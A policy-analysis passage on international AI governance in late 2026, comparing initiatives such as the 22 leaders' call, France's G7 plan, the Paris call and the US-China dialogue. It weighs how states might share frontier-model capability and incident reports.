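On 21 September, 22 leaders endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had launched. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them (Hindustan Times, 2026). The signatories asked developers for mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess risks.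 They also asked governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious incidents.

The call's most ambitious request is for United Nations members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a defined capability threshold. This implies some form of capability reporting, because someone would have to tell the institution that a model had crossed the threshold. The call does not specify who would file the reports and gives no figures for the threshold.

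France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings in September and October to seek G7 support for a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), relaying Politico Europe, says she told the French Senate that the United States would not join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for its own assessment. An unnamed White House official called the plan vaguely defined and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings together government and industry.

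After the October meeting, France published a statement in its own name as chair that mentioned the group only as something to consider. The G7 (2026) did agree to start discussing how to make different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare, which is a milder step. Le Hénanff planned to resume talks on the group in December. France hosted a G7 summit early that month, but it covered competition and the key inputs into AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No result of the ministerial talks appears to be public.

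Macron had more success with a looser group. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Global News names Japan as a supporter, but Stanciuc does not.

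The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to "establishing a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", which common technical standards and testing tools would support. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) summarises the other commitments. Signatories would strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish evaluation results that are not sensitive. Developers should disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluations and be able to switch a model off.

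These commitments come closer to capability reports than the other initiatives that governments signed. However, they are voluntary, and the French announcement sets no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). Of the six governments, only France has a developer on Epoch's list. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made promises about disclosure that the US government has declined to make.

Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, joined the Paris meeting and offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute. He also wants to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with an emphasis on international standards. He is not known to have proposed exchanging developers' reports, but the G20 would be a suitable place to propose it. Its members include the home states of all twelve developers on Epoch's list, and it backed the exchanges of tax and bank data.

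The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September the two countries agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Bessent says he expects the dialogue to cover good practice in testing models before release and in keeping humans in control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Each government would then learn how the other tests models, but not the results for any model.

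Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state-linked Global Times reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Both sides promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

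Domestically, the Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments from companies, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. According to PYMNTS, the accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. A foreign government would learn nothing from it unless a company chose to share information.

OpenAI has gone further than the US government in calling for international institutions. In June it called for an organisation that could help the world coordinate, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as Gizmodo reports. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs then called for countries to measure capabilities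 in compatible ways. He also said companies should have to give prompt written notice to organisations whose security their models had bypassed. The post appeared on 9 September, the day before OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

| Initiative | Capability information | Training compute | Incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call by 22 leaders | Implied by a possible UN body | None reported | Shared reports of serious cases | Political appeal |
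| French plan for a G7 group | Joint tests and shared risk information | None reported | Shared | US declined; talks to resume |
| Paris call | Common evaluations; non-sensitive results made public | None reported | Early warnings | Signed, voluntary |
| Britain's G20 plans | Standards, with no reports proposed | None reported | None reported | Due in 2027 |
| US–China dialogue | Testing methods only | None reported | Direct alert channel | Agreed |
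| White House accord | No reports to governments known | None reported | None reported | Signed, voluntary |
| OpenAI's proposals | Expert analysis and compatible measurements | None reported | Notice to affected organisations | Proposed |

Governments agree most readily to share information about incidents, probably because an incident gives them an obvious reason to contact each other. Officials have much less to act on immediately when they receive a FLOP count.

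### Burden and rivals

The White House official's worry about bureaucracy has some basis. If each of 21 partners asked two questions about every quarterly report, a developer could face 168 questions a year. The home regulator could combine duplicates and answer many of the questions from its files. Forwarding a report the developer has already filed takes the developer almost no work, so regulators would do most of the extra work. Bureaucracy would be a stronger objection if the scheme began by creating a new institution instead of using an existing form.

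A more serious worry is that partner governments have companies to promote. Canada's government said in the autumn that it would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, according to Global News. Macron said at the December summit that Europe could win the AI race and wanted to. An American developer could reasonably object to its test results going to governments that back its competitors. Sending those governments only a basic notice would address much of this concern, since a compute range and a list of crossed danger thresholds would be of little use to Cohere's engineers.

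The argument about China is different because the states involved might use the information in a military rivalry. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that pausing AI development would give China an advantage, and notes that some experts suggest a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. Reporting is a smaller step than pausing, since developers can keep training models while they report. But Chinese intelligence could still learn from a leaked report which American model was most worth stealing.

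Better information might also slow a race if each government currently overestimates the other's progress. Bessent says one purpose of the dialogue with China is to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But if a report showed that an American developer had started a training run ten times larger than any in China, Chinese officials might decide to speed up. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

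### What could persuade a state to join

The European Union could use access to its market as leverage, since developers already have duties there before they release a large model. Other states could add pressure by buying AI services only from companies whose home regulator took part in the exchange, a measure similar to the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues proposed for uncertified countries. However, the penalty would fall partly on companies, which can't order their governments to share reports, and partly on their customers. A hospital might have to stop using an American model long before the US government changed its policy. The aim would be for companies with foreign customers to lobby their own governments to take part, as OpenAI already lobbies for common standards.

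Access to chips is a stronger inducement for countries with data centres. The November export rule shows that the United States can set different terms for different countries and owners. It could, for example, drop the licence requirement for a country whose compute providers reported their largest customers. But the United States controls much of the chip supply, so other states can't offer it chips in return for taking part, and it is the country that most needs persuading. Using chips this way would also strengthen the European argument for depending less on American technology.

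Altman's forum would make AI models "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). In June, the G7 pitched a similar "trusted partnership" to the heads of AI companies for sharing frontier models (The National, 2026). Such access would appeal to governments that want the best models for cyber defence.

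But the United States suspended access to Anthropic's models at short notice that same month, so governments have reason to doubt that such access would last. Relying on it could also weaken the safety purpose of the exchange, because a government that read an alarming report about an American model might hesitate to restrict that model for fear of losing access to the next one. States should therefore receive warnings about dangerous models whether or not they are customers in good standing.

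Technical help suits countries with small regulators. The 22 leaders called for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and Britain has offered its institute's knowledge. But such help mainly attracts states that would want to join anyway, and countries need time to build a working regulator with it, as the slow growth of the tax exchanges in Africa suggests.

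Reciprocity would give members a reason to keep sending reports, but a strict rule would exclude all 18 states without a developer in the earlier example and offer the United States little. A looser version could let states contribute compute providers' records, incident reports or local tests instead. Each state could also promise to apply the same filing rules to any developer it hosted later. That promise would require nothing of Kenya today, but it would matter a great deal to France if Mistral grew.

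### Three possible memberships

The table assumes France would join any of the groups. Its counts are based on Epoch's twelve developers, so they are a better guide to proportions than to the current number of companies.

| | Willing states without the US | US-led group without China | Group with the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with a home state in the group | 1, or 2 with Saudi Arabia | 8, or 9 with Saudi Arabia | 11, or 12 with Saudi Arabia |
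| Likely content | EU filings, compute providers' records, members' own tests | Full reports, including models in internal use, if US law required them | Basic notices, testing methods and incident alerts |
| Main obstacle | American developers could withhold information or delay releases | No federal filing and little interest in Washington | Distrust, and disputes over chips |

A group of willing states could start soonest. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports that France and Germany announced a partnership on AI safety and development in July. Singapore has proposed an incident-reporting pilot. According to Epoch's figures, a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have left the group with no reports from developers based in its own member states. Its most valuable source would be the model reports that American developers already file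 with the AI Office in Brussels.

Using them depends on the European Union, which had no official representative at the Paris meeting, according to Arab48. It also depends on companies continuing to release their models in Europe, since a developer could delay a launch there to postpone its report. The tax exchanges have worked even though the United States only partly participates, but its absence would weaken an AI exchange far more.

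A US-led group would have much better information, especially about models before release. It would need a federal law on reporting and sharing. The new Democratic majorities in Congress might pass one, though Trump could veto it and has shown little interest in sharing. The drawback for other members is that Washington would probably decide who could join and could suspend a partner during an unrelated dispute. Written conditions for entry and suspension would protect them somewhat. SiliconANGLE cites Brookings analysts who think the G7 should accept the AI industry's offer to help set standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable.

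Including China would cover nearly every developer on the list but would probably produce the least detailed reports. China's existing registry doesn't include training compute, and the American and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of leaving out its most important models. Some Chinese developers would also have a strong reason to report their compute falsely. A developer that had trained a model on American chips in a third country, or on chips obtained in breach of export rules, could expose its supplier by reporting where and how it did the work, and the United States might then cut off that access.

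The dispute over chips is getting harder to avoid. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip curbs as one threat to the improvement in US-China relations. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thinks farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chip controls. A Chinese report might therefore have to leave out hardware and give compute only as a range, which would be hard to check.

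These groups could operate at the same time, with willing states exchanging the European filings while the United States and China used their alert channel. If both arrangements used the same incident categories, warnings could pass between them without being reclassified, and a government that later joined the fuller exchange would already be familiar with part of the form. Japan might prefer this gradual approach. After the Paris meeting, its Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways.
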